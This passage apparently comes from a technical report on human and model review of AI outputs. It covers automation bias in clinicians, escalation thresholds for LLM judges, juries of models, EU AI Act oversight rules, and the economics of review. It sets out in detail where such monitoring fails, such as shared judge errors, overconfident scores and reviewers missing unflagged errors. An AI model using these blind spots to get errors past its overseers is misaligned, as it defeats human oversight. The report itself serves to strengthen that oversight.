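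So a person can approve a wrong output without any automation bias, by making the same mistake as the model. Measures against automation bias won't help with those errors. The AI still did more good than harm overall in this experiment. Physicians included the correct diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%.

### Why reviewers go along with a draft

Psychologists first described automation bias long before language models, in aviation, where pilots looked for less information once an automated system had given them a cue. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The effect may not be specific to machines, though. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the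 same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

People defer more to AI when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much of the same work as making one. This may be why AI has helped clinicians more reliably in finding things in images than in open-ended diagnosis.

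A draft can also determine what the reviewer looks for, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, a reply about stomach viruses may contain no false statements, but a reviewer checking its accuracy may never ask whether a child with those symptoms needs emergency care. This makes omissions particularly hard for people to catch, as they were for the model judges in earlier sections.

Rare errors are harder to catch, too. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Nature*, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Biro's team suggested that something similar had happened to their physicians, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but the simulation couldn't test this because it didn't vary the number of faulty drafts.

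If the same thing happens with AI outputs, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 40% because errors have become so rare. Users then get 3 wrong outputs per 1,000 instead of 15, but the reviewer removes only 2 errors per 1,000 instead of 35, for about the same amount of reading. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an opinion piece, similarly argues that people trust accurate systems more, and that the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

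Reviewers usually see far fewer errors in daily use than in the experiments, so they may catch a smaller share of them. Faulty outputs made up 22% of the drafts in Biro's simulation and half of the recommendations in one group of the Pakistani trial.

Workload probably makes this worse, because vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that marks polyps. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

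### Asking for a judgement first

One remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers answer before they see the AI's output. The *EduPanel* experts did this, and it may have protected them. They failed to flag 56% of the planted wrong scores, but changed their own rating after only 21% of them. So in at least a third of cases, an expert neither challenged the wrong score nor moved toward it.

An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to leave a rating alone, so the low number of revisions is weak support for Dong and colleagues' view that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. It is more concerning that the experts changed only 17% of their ratings after seeing correct AI scores. Their average error still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the study had no group that scored the videos twice without AI scores, so practice may account for some of the gain.

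*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing clinicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answer. Seventy clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. However, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

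This result is weak evidence against judging first. The model alone scored nearly 90%, so anything that made clinicians follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. A review step has to work when the model is wrong, and the trial included no planted errors to test that.

The order in which the clinician and the AI answered also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The advice to record opinions before conferring therefore applies to the AI as well as to people.

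Writing a complete answer before reading the draft would remove most of the benefit of having a draft. A quicker method is for the reviewer to read the source and note the two or three points the output must contain before reading the draft. For the child with ketoacidosis, "needs emergency care" would have been enough. None of these experiments tested a note this short, but it at least addresses omissions, which highlighting can't easily do.

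### Highlighting doubtful passages

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings from other models. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from GPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw GPT-5.1's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy score with a red, yellow or green light. The score averaged ratings from three models of different families.

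The group with warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the best evidence here that a change in the display can make physicians more careful with a language model's advice. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. The result also depends on the three models detecting planted errors, and a green light on an error they all missed could do harm.

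The eye-tracking study gives an idea of how much harm. With $h$ for the share of errors that the system highlights, $c_1$ and $c_0$ for the reader's catch rates on highlighted and unhighlighted errors, and $c$ for the catch rate without highlighting, highlighting helps only if

$$h>\frac{c-c_0}{c_1-c_0}$$

The readers caught 71% of the relevant cancers without AI and 39% when the AI failed to mark them. If they caught 90% of marked errors and 39% of unmarked ones, the system would have to mark at least 63% of all errors (0.32/0.51) to match their 71% without AI. The exact numbers won't carry over from mammograms to text, but a system that marks too few errors can make a good reader worse. Highlighting suits unsupported claims and doubtful figures better than missing warnings, which leave no text to highlight.

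### Explaining the answer

Many systems try to help reviewers by showing them the model's reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The first group worked alone. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw its step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

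Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The table shows how often each group gave the model's first diagnosis as their own. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| What the radiologist saw | Model right | Followed when model was right | Followed when model was wrong |
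|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists rejected wrong advice least often when they saw the list, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors, but the table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning seems mainly to have made radiologists more willing to accept right answers.

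Part of the gain also came from better advice, since the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect, although this left out many of the cases where AI support could matter most. A long explanation is therefore a weak safeguard in a review step. Showing reviewers the source sentence that supports a claim should help more, because they can check the claim without relying on the model's explanation.

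### Training, planted errors and lighter queues

Training alone is not enough, since the physicians in both trials of faulty advice had taken courses. Neither trial had an untrained group, so the training may still have helped. Experience seems to help, judging by the mammogram experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

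Planting errors in the normal queue counters the rarity problem by making errors more common. Airport security already does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Those volunteers were searching images, and it is uncertain whether the same schedule would work for people reading summaries. But a builder who already plants errors to measure the catch rate, as an earlier section recommended, can tell reviewers what they missed with little extra work.

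The evidence for limiting how many outputs each person reviews is mostly indirect, because none of these trials assigned groups different numbers of outputs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that a New York health system generated drafts for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Generating drafts only on request would spare staff much of the reading without rushing them. A builder can set a limit for the remaining outputs by planting similar errors early and late in a shift and seeing when the catch rate starts to fall.

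### When the model knows more than the reviewer

A person can change right answers to wrong ones, as can a model that rewrites drafts. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, physicians using GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also did worse than the model alone.

By their figures, the model would get 80 of every 100 cases right, and the radiologists would reject about 6 of those diagnoses, along with about 14 of the 20 wrong ones. To match the model's accuracy, they would have to replace at least 6 of those 14 with the right diagnosis. Because the model alone was more accurate, they must have corrected fewer than that. Rejecting a wrong answer is useful if the case then goes to someone better informed, but much less so if the reviewer has to supply a new answer on the spot.

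Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4, so this problem is likely to grow. But written cases put the physician at a disadvantage, because all the relevant information is in the text. In practice, a physician can examine the patient or remember that a drug the patient took last month caused a rash. People are most useful as reviewers when they have information the model lacks, and a review form can ask them for it.

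### Several people instead of one

In the screening figures at the start of this report, two radiologists found more breast cancers than one. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI support could replace part of this double reading. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to Sánchez, the readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

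When cancers that surfaced between screenings are counted, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers and double reading caught 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. This is consistent with the experiments with wrong suggestions, because an AI that is usually right can improve the average result even if radiologists do worse on the cases it gets wrong. So a second person isn't always the best choice for a second reading.

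Several reviewers can also miss the same error. In the *EduPanel* experiment, the narrator of a biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one admitted to not knowing enough biology to tell. The model judge caught the mistake.

Ordinary readers can judge public claims surprisingly well if there are enough of them. In 2021 Jennifer Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate 207 news articles from only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with three professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Averaging cancelled out some individual mistakes and political leanings, but it wouldn't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, such as the right dose in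 a patient's letter.

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, goes further and looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Contributors write notes on misleading posts, other contributors rate them, and X shows a note to everyone only if it gets enough support across viewpoints. Since 2025 AI systems have also been able to write notes, but people still decide which ones appear. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts how helpful rater $u$ will find note $n$ as

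$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the rater and the note lean the same way, so it accounts for partisan support. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint and has to exceed a threshold.

Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. In the larger group, 90% approve the first note, compared with 10% in the smaller group, while 70% of each group approve the second. The first note gets more approvals, 74 to 70, but the algorithm favours the second because the first note's support mostly reflects which side its raters are on.

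Notes that pass seem to be accurate. A 2024 study in *JAMA* checked 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found about 97% of them entirely accurate. But this pre-release review is slow and lets few notes through, and the misleading post stays up in the meantime. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of about 1.76 million notes had never reached the public, and that those published in 2025 had taken two weeks on average.

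Few products could wait that long, but a builder can apply the same principle by choosing reviewers who tend to object to different things. For a patient leaflet, approval from a surgeon and a former patient would be more reassuring than approval from two surgeons. Reviewers with different viewpoints can still find the same false statement helpful, so their agreement doesn't prove that it's true.

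### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include some used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. According to INNOQ's *Article 14* page, the requirement means that people can monitor, understand and override the system, and intervene in its operation.

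The Act also names automation bias. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The trials in Pakistan suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is also hard to enforce, and that by focusing on providers, the Act pays too little attention to design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning from the software's maker can't fix the problem a hospital creates by giving a physician 200 drafts to approve in an afternoon.

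Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch. A person who reviews one case at a time also can't easily tell how well the system works overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. A builder who wants evidence that the oversight works therefore needs the audits and planted errors described earlier, whether or not the law requires them.

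The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses the word "separately", which rules out one person deciding and another countersigning. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

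None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed it (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

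## Deciding which outputs go to a person

If a reviewer has time to check only 100 of the day's 1,000 outputs, the builder has to decide which 100. That decision should take into account both how likely each output is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. Suppose an answer about a restaurant has a 40% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost the user $5. The expected loss is $2. An answer about a drug dose with a 2% chance of an error that would cost $5,000 has an expected loss of $100, so it should go to the reviewer first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

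The same reasoning gives a cutoff when the number of reviews isn't fixed. With $p$ for the probability that an output is wrong, $L$ for the loss if the error reaches the user, $R$ for the cost of a review and $h$ for the share of errors the reviewer catches, a review pays for itself if

$$p>\frac{R}{h\,L}$$

If a review costs $5 and an error that reaches a user costs $500, a reviewer who catches every error should see every output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer catches only a third of errors, as physicians did when they checked AI-drafted replies to patients, the cutoff rises to 3%.

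Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, apply a similar rule to content moderation. In their experiments a review costs 64% as much as an error, so a perfect reviewer should see only posts that the model has more than a 64% chance of misjudging. (Their published cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, and a builder who copied it would halve that cutoff to 32%.)

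### Ways to pick the cases

The hard part is estimating $p$. The table lists six common reasons for sending an output to a person.

| Trigger | What the person sees | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Verdicts the judge rates as uncertain | Confident mistakes |
| Variation across repeated answers | Outputs whose verdict changes from run to run | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
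| Disagreement within a jury | Split votes | Mistakes all the judges share |
| Type of case | Categories with many past errors | Errors in categories that used to be safe |
| Stakes | Outputs where an error would do the most harm | Frequent small errors |
| Random selection | A fixed share of everything | Most individual errors |

A useful confidence score is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two chatbot answers people would prefer and how confident it was. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.55.

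Newer models do much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.83 to 0.91 for GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence on three benchmarks, though the tasks were different. But confidence can still be useless when the judge has no reference to check a response against. On 200 general chatbot responses without a reference, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, while its average confidence was 0.96.

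Asking a model the same question again often reveals little. In Li and colleagues' test, Jev, which returns only probabilities (see the section on voting), gave the same verdict on all 96 repeated requests. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 95 of its 1,850 verdicts, but only three of those had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.9 would already have sent the other 92 to a person.

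The type of case can be a better guide than confidence. Jev came within about two points of GPT-6 when it could read the verdict directly from the text, as when checking a claim against its source. On logic puzzles, it was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-6. A builder who finds such a gap can escalate every case of that type, regardless of confidence.

Builders can also combine triggers. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, flags a record for human review if the verdict is uncertain, the three judgments differ or their average confidence is below 0.8. In Bachar and colleagues' system, the model also gives a reason for its uncertainty. If evidence is missing, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the moderation policy doesn't cover the case, someone needs to change the policy, since another reviewer would have the same difficulty.

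### Setting the threshold on labelled cases

A judge that reports 90% confidence may be right only 75% of the time, so a builder can't simply set the threshold at the desired accuracy. *Trust or Escalate*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, chooses the threshold from labelled cases instead. The builder picks a maximum rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, $\delta$. The method then has four steps:

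1. Estimate the judge's confidence in each case. The judge sees five examples of one person's past choices and predicts what that person would choose now. It repeats this with examples from four other people. The confidence is the average probability of the more likely verdict. If the five predictions give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.75.
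2. Collect several hundred cases that people have labelled, and run the judge on them.
3. Start with a very high threshold and lower it gradually. At each level, calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be among the cases above the threshold. Stop before this upper bound exceeds $\alpha$.
4. Pass the cases below the threshold to a stronger judge with its own threshold. Cases that no judge settles are left for people.

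With $n$ cases above the threshold $\lambda$ and $w$ disagreements among them, the upper bound is

$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda)=\sup\{R: P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le w)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the highest true rate at which $w$ or fewer disagreements would occur with probability at least $\delta$. The table shows an invented example with 300 labelled cases and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ set at 10%.

| Minimum confidence | Cases | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
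|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | 11.1% |

The builder sets the threshold at 0.80, so the judge decides two thirds of the cases and escalates the rest. The observed rate at 0.70 is also below 10%, but that could easily be luck. When Jung and colleagues set GPT-4's threshold from observed rates alone, it met the target on chatbot answers in only 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

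In a chain of three judges, any threshold could be bad, so each judge gets a failure probability of $\delta/3$. The chance that at least one judge exceeds the limit is then at most $\delta$.

### Coverage and cost

Jung and colleagues' chain used the small model Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the chain settled 63% of cases, which would leave 37% for people to review. The two cheaper models settled more than four fifths of that 63%. The chain met the target in 91% of the random splits, whereas GPT-4 judging every case alone agreed with people only about 78% of the time. On summaries, with a target of 90%, the chain settled 56% of cases, which would leave 44% for people.

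With five predictions in step 1, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one prediction, it cost 0.66 times as much and still settled 61% of the cases, about two percentage points fewer than with five. The other four predictions may not be needed for good calibration either. GPT-4 kept at least three quarters of the improvement in calibration when its examples had random labels instead of people's real choices.

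Li and colleagues tested a chain of current models in which Jev settles the cases it is confident about and GPT-6 judges the rest. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the chain sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On two harder sets, it sent 74% to GPT-6, matched GPT-6's accuracy and cost a quarter less. About 100 labelled cases were enough to choose a threshold, as long as the researchers used a cautious bound on accuracy instead of the observed accuracy. This reduced the chance of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy from 45% to about 5%.

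### What the guarantee covers

*Trust or Escalate* guarantees a level of agreement with the majority of human labellers, who can be wrong. If most people believe an outdated fact, a judge that repeats it will meet the target. Combining several people's labels into one also hides how much they disagreed, which often makes judges appear to match or surpass people, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026). In the *Trust or Escalate* data, the majority included an average of 90% of labellers on the cases the chain of judges settled and 82% on those it left unsettled. A person who reviews an escalated case may therefore give an opinion that another reviewer wouldn't share.

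An agreement target is also too easy to meet when most outputs are correct. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a judge that confidently approves everything meets a 10% limit on disagreement. For pre-release review, a builder should apply the limit only to approvals and set it well below the overall error rate. Showing with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of approvals are wrong takes at least 230 labelled approvals with no errors.

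*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that limits factual errors instead of disagreements. When the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still unsure, the system flags the case for a person. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B judged answers to general-knowledge questions. With an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of cases the model could settle from 7% to 82%. It settled only 2% with a limit of 10% and none with a limit of 5%, so a strict limit on a weak judge leaves nearly all cases to people.

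Both methods assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers. The chain still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but at the 85% target it settled 55% of cases instead of 63%.

Results with other judges were worse. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested two chains of open models on four datasets. The original confidence method should have met its target in 90% of runs, but it reached that rate in only two of the eight settings. In the worst setting, the rate was 37%. Training a separate model to estimate confidence improved all eight results, but six were still below 90%.

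Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that higher confidence means less disagreement. In theory, though, a procedure that stops at the first failed threshold stays valid even when that assumption is false, so something else probably contributed. A builder should check any threshold on labelled outputs that were not used to choose it.

### Mistakes that every judge accepts

A system that escalates only split votes will release any wrong output that all the judges approve. In *JuryProbe*'s test with altered numbers, all the judges approved a fifth of the false claims. A high confidence threshold has a similar weakness. Jev gave its maximum confidence on 2,332 of Li and colleagues' items, and on all but two of these, Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong. By the answer key, both were wrong on about 50, though the key itself may be wrong on some of those. Checking these items with GPT-6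 would have caught almost none of Jev's errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in Decider, another model that returns only a verdict and probabilities. Three language models repeated its most confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent.

A stronger model can catch some of the mistakes that every judge on a jury makes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes 45 proofs that three model judges passed and a human grader failed. GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of them without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with the human's fail on 15. The grading scale partly caused the original disagreements. The human gave 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round a mostly correct proof up to a pass or down to a clear fail.

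Human reviewers can miss errors that models share if they see only the items on which the models disagree. To correct the labels in several hallucination tests, *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had two people recheck only the items on which the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. If all three were wrong in the same way, nobody rechecked the item, and the mistake stayed in the corrected answer key.

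People should therefore also review a random sample of the unanimous approvals, mainly to measure how often such approvals are wrong. Suppose a jury unanimously approves 800 outputs a day and 1% of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who checks 40 at random will find an error only every two or three days, which prevents very little harm directly. After a week, the reviewer will have checked 280 approvals and found about three errors. If a change of model raised the error rate to 10%, the reviewer would find about four errors a day, even if the jury disagreed no more often than before.

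Mixing these outputs in with the escalated ones, without a label, helps keep the reviewer from assuming they are fine. A builder can also sample high-stakes outputs more heavily, as long as the estimate adjusts for the different sampling rates. For example, an error found in a group sampled at 5% counts as 20 errors.

### Translations and database queries

Smartling, a translation company, tested a jury that decides whether a machine translation needs a human editor (Norris and Yanishevsky, 2026, *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*). The jury is meant to hold back any text with an error that a professional linguist would rate as major or critical. Three models, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, assess each translation. A formula fitted to earlier labelled translations turns their verdicts into a probability that the text is fit to publish. The test covered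 three prompts and 695 logistics, IT and media texts, translated from English into eight languages.

In the researchers' own figures, the three-model jury beat its best member in four of nine comparisons, tied in two and did worse in three, although they report that the jury matched or beat its best member in nearly every condition. Its highest score was 0.582 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for publishable and unpublishable texts. If 85% of the texts were fit to publish, publishing every text would score 0.46. These results are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that fully automated release is viable.

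The formula also produced some strange results. With the prompt written specially for this decision, the published weights imply that a media text passes when all three models object, and goes to an editor only when Claude objects and Gemini approves. An IT text goes to an editor whenever GPT-5.4 approves it, even if the other two models also approve. The formula probably reflects chance patterns in the labelled data. Three yes-or-no verdicts have only eight combinations, so a builder can list what the formula does with each one before using it.

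A simpler rule is to release an output only if every judge approves it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this on SQL, the language of database queries. Six open models each wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop, and committees of one to six of these models judged the 492 queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the same data as a human-written one on ten test databases. In the proposed system, a person reviews whatever the committee rejects.

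Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three judges also approved nearly all the correct queries, but somewhat under 60% of the wrong ones. More than half of the wrong queries could therefore still run without a person seeing them. Committees of four or five approved fewer wrong queries but sent more correct ones to a person. All these rates are rough because the models that wrote the queries made few mistakes.

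The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was good at telling which of CodeLlama 34B's queries were correct, while CodeLlama itself did no better than chance. A builder should therefore test a committee on queries from the model it will review.

### Showing a person where to look

A person who receives a doubtful case still has to find the fault. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated how much time a system could save by pointing to the fault. SNAP is the US food-aid programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% of benefits or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. States already measure these errors by drawing a random sample of households every month. Auditors then re-examine the files and interview the recipients again.

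The simulation used these audit records to compare three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest for errors. In the second, an AI system flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. The third combines the two. Reviewers check the flags in order of risk, then search the cases without flags.

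Of the 26 states and Washington, D.C., that started at or above the 6% limit, risk scores alone brought 25 below it, AI flags alone 19, and the combination 26. Where both methods succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination. AI flags alone often fell short because an AI system can't find a household's unreported income if nothing in the file mentions it.

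No AI system read any case files for this study, and the savings depend heavily on its assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. A reviewer would need five minutes per flag and would fix 80% of the real errors flagged, or 7.7 errors per hour. Searching one part of a case without a flag would take ten minutes and succeed half the time, which is only three errors per hour even if every part searched contained one. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of searches without a flag to 80% in the simulation, risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combination, instead of seven times as much.

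The assumed accuracy is plausible but hasn't been tested on benefit files. When Bianchi and colleagues' checker for research papers flagged an error, it was right about as often as assumed, but it caught only 60% of planted errors. At that detection rate, the simulated combination would still bring 25 of the 27 below the limit.

A model that lists likely faults for a person to check is often called a critic. Critics could also help with the translations that Smartling's jury rejects. Norris and Yanishevsky suggest prompting a second jury to name each error and its severity, so that the linguist knows what to look at. The traffic-light warnings in the previous section raised physicians' scores, but they only showed how far to trust a recommendation, not what was wrong with it.

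A critic's flags can also draw reviewers' attention away from errors the critic missed. In the combined method, when a case had flags, reviewers checked only those. A version in which they also searched the unflagged parts brought all 27 below the limit but usually cost more. Real reviewers may skip those parts without being told to, like the breast-screening readers who missed more cancers when the AI hadn't marked them. A builder can test for this by planting two errors in the same output, letting the critic flag only one, and counting how often the reviewer finds the other.

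## Counting the cost against direct output

Direct output is faster and cheaper than any review, so a review step has to prevent enough harm to make up the difference. Its costs are:

- model calls, for the reviews and for any new drafts
- the user's waiting time
- people's time, for reviewing outputs and looking into flags
- correct outputs that the review blocks or spoils
- upkeep of the tests, which the builder has to repeat after each change of model or prompt

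It is easy to overlook blocked answers and test upkeep, because neither appears on the model provider's bill.

### The break-even rule

Review pays when the errors it catches, multiplied by the harm each would have done, are worth more than the cost of reviewing everything plus the cost of the false alarms. With $b$, $c$ and $f$ again standing for the base error rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate, this means

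$$b\,c\,L > K + (1-b)\,f\,A$$

where $L$ is the harm avoided by catching an error (after subtracting the cost of fixing it), $K$ is the cost of one review and $A$ is the cost of a false alarm.

Consider a chat assistant that answers cooking questions and a system that writes research reports for investors. All the figures here are assumptions:

- In both cases, 5% of outputs are wrong. A wrong chat answer does 50 cents' worth of harm and a wrong report $5,000.
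- People's time costs $1 a minute.
- Flagging a correct chat answer costs 10 cents, because the user gets no answer. Flagging a correct report costs someone half an hour.
- A model's review costs 0.2 cents for a chat answer and $2 for a report, and a jury of five costs five times as much. A person needs two minutes for a chat answer and an hour for a report.
- The single model has the same error rates as the reviewer in the running example. The jury decides by majority and catches only a few more errors, because its members share many mistakes. The person catches 60% of errors, which is generous given the experiments described earlier.

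| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Cost of reviewing 1,000 chat answers | Net gain, chat answers | Cost of reviewing 1,000 reports | Net gain, reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One model | 35 | 95 | $2 | $6 | $2,000 | $170,150 |
| Jury of five | 38 | 57 | $10 | $3 | $10,000 | $178,290 |
| Person | 30 | 38 | $2,000 | −$1,989 | $60,000 | $88,860 |

For the chat answers, the single model's false alarms cost almost five times as much as its reviews. Human review would be worth its cost only if each wrong answer did at least about $67 of harm.

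Every reviewer beats direct output for the reports, but a builder still needs to compare each added reviewer with the cheaper arrangement, because the addition can cost more than it saves. The jury gains $8,140 more than the single model only because it catches three more errors. If it caught 35, as the single model does, it would gain $6,860 less than the single model. A person who read the 870 reports that the single model passed would catch about nine of the remaining 15 errors, if the person and the model miss errors independently. That would prevent $45,000 of harm but take $52,200 worth of time.

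The results also depend on how often the drafting model is wrong. If only 0.5% of outputs were wrong, review by a single model would lose about $10 per 1,000 chat answers but still gain about $12,500 per 1,000 reports. Review by a person would lose about $46,000 per 1,000 reports.

The table leaves out the cost of waiting. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put a price on each minute of delay as well as on each error. At $1 a minute, a review that makes users wait five seconds costs $83 per 1,000 chat answers, far more than the $6 it gains. The table also leaves out the cost of testing. Labelling 200 outputs at ten minutes each costs $2,000, and the chat review would need about 330,000 answers to recover that even if waiting cost nothing.

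The harm of an error is usually the hardest figure to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson define its price as the sum that would leave an organisation indifferent between paying it and suffering the error. For a wrong medical diagnosis, they start from a malpractice payout of about $500,000 and one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses. If two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error and one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, the price is

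$$\$500{,}000\times\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}}{\tfrac{1}{100}}\approx\$333$$

This is roughly what an error costs the doctor or the insurer. It leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that used it would check too little.
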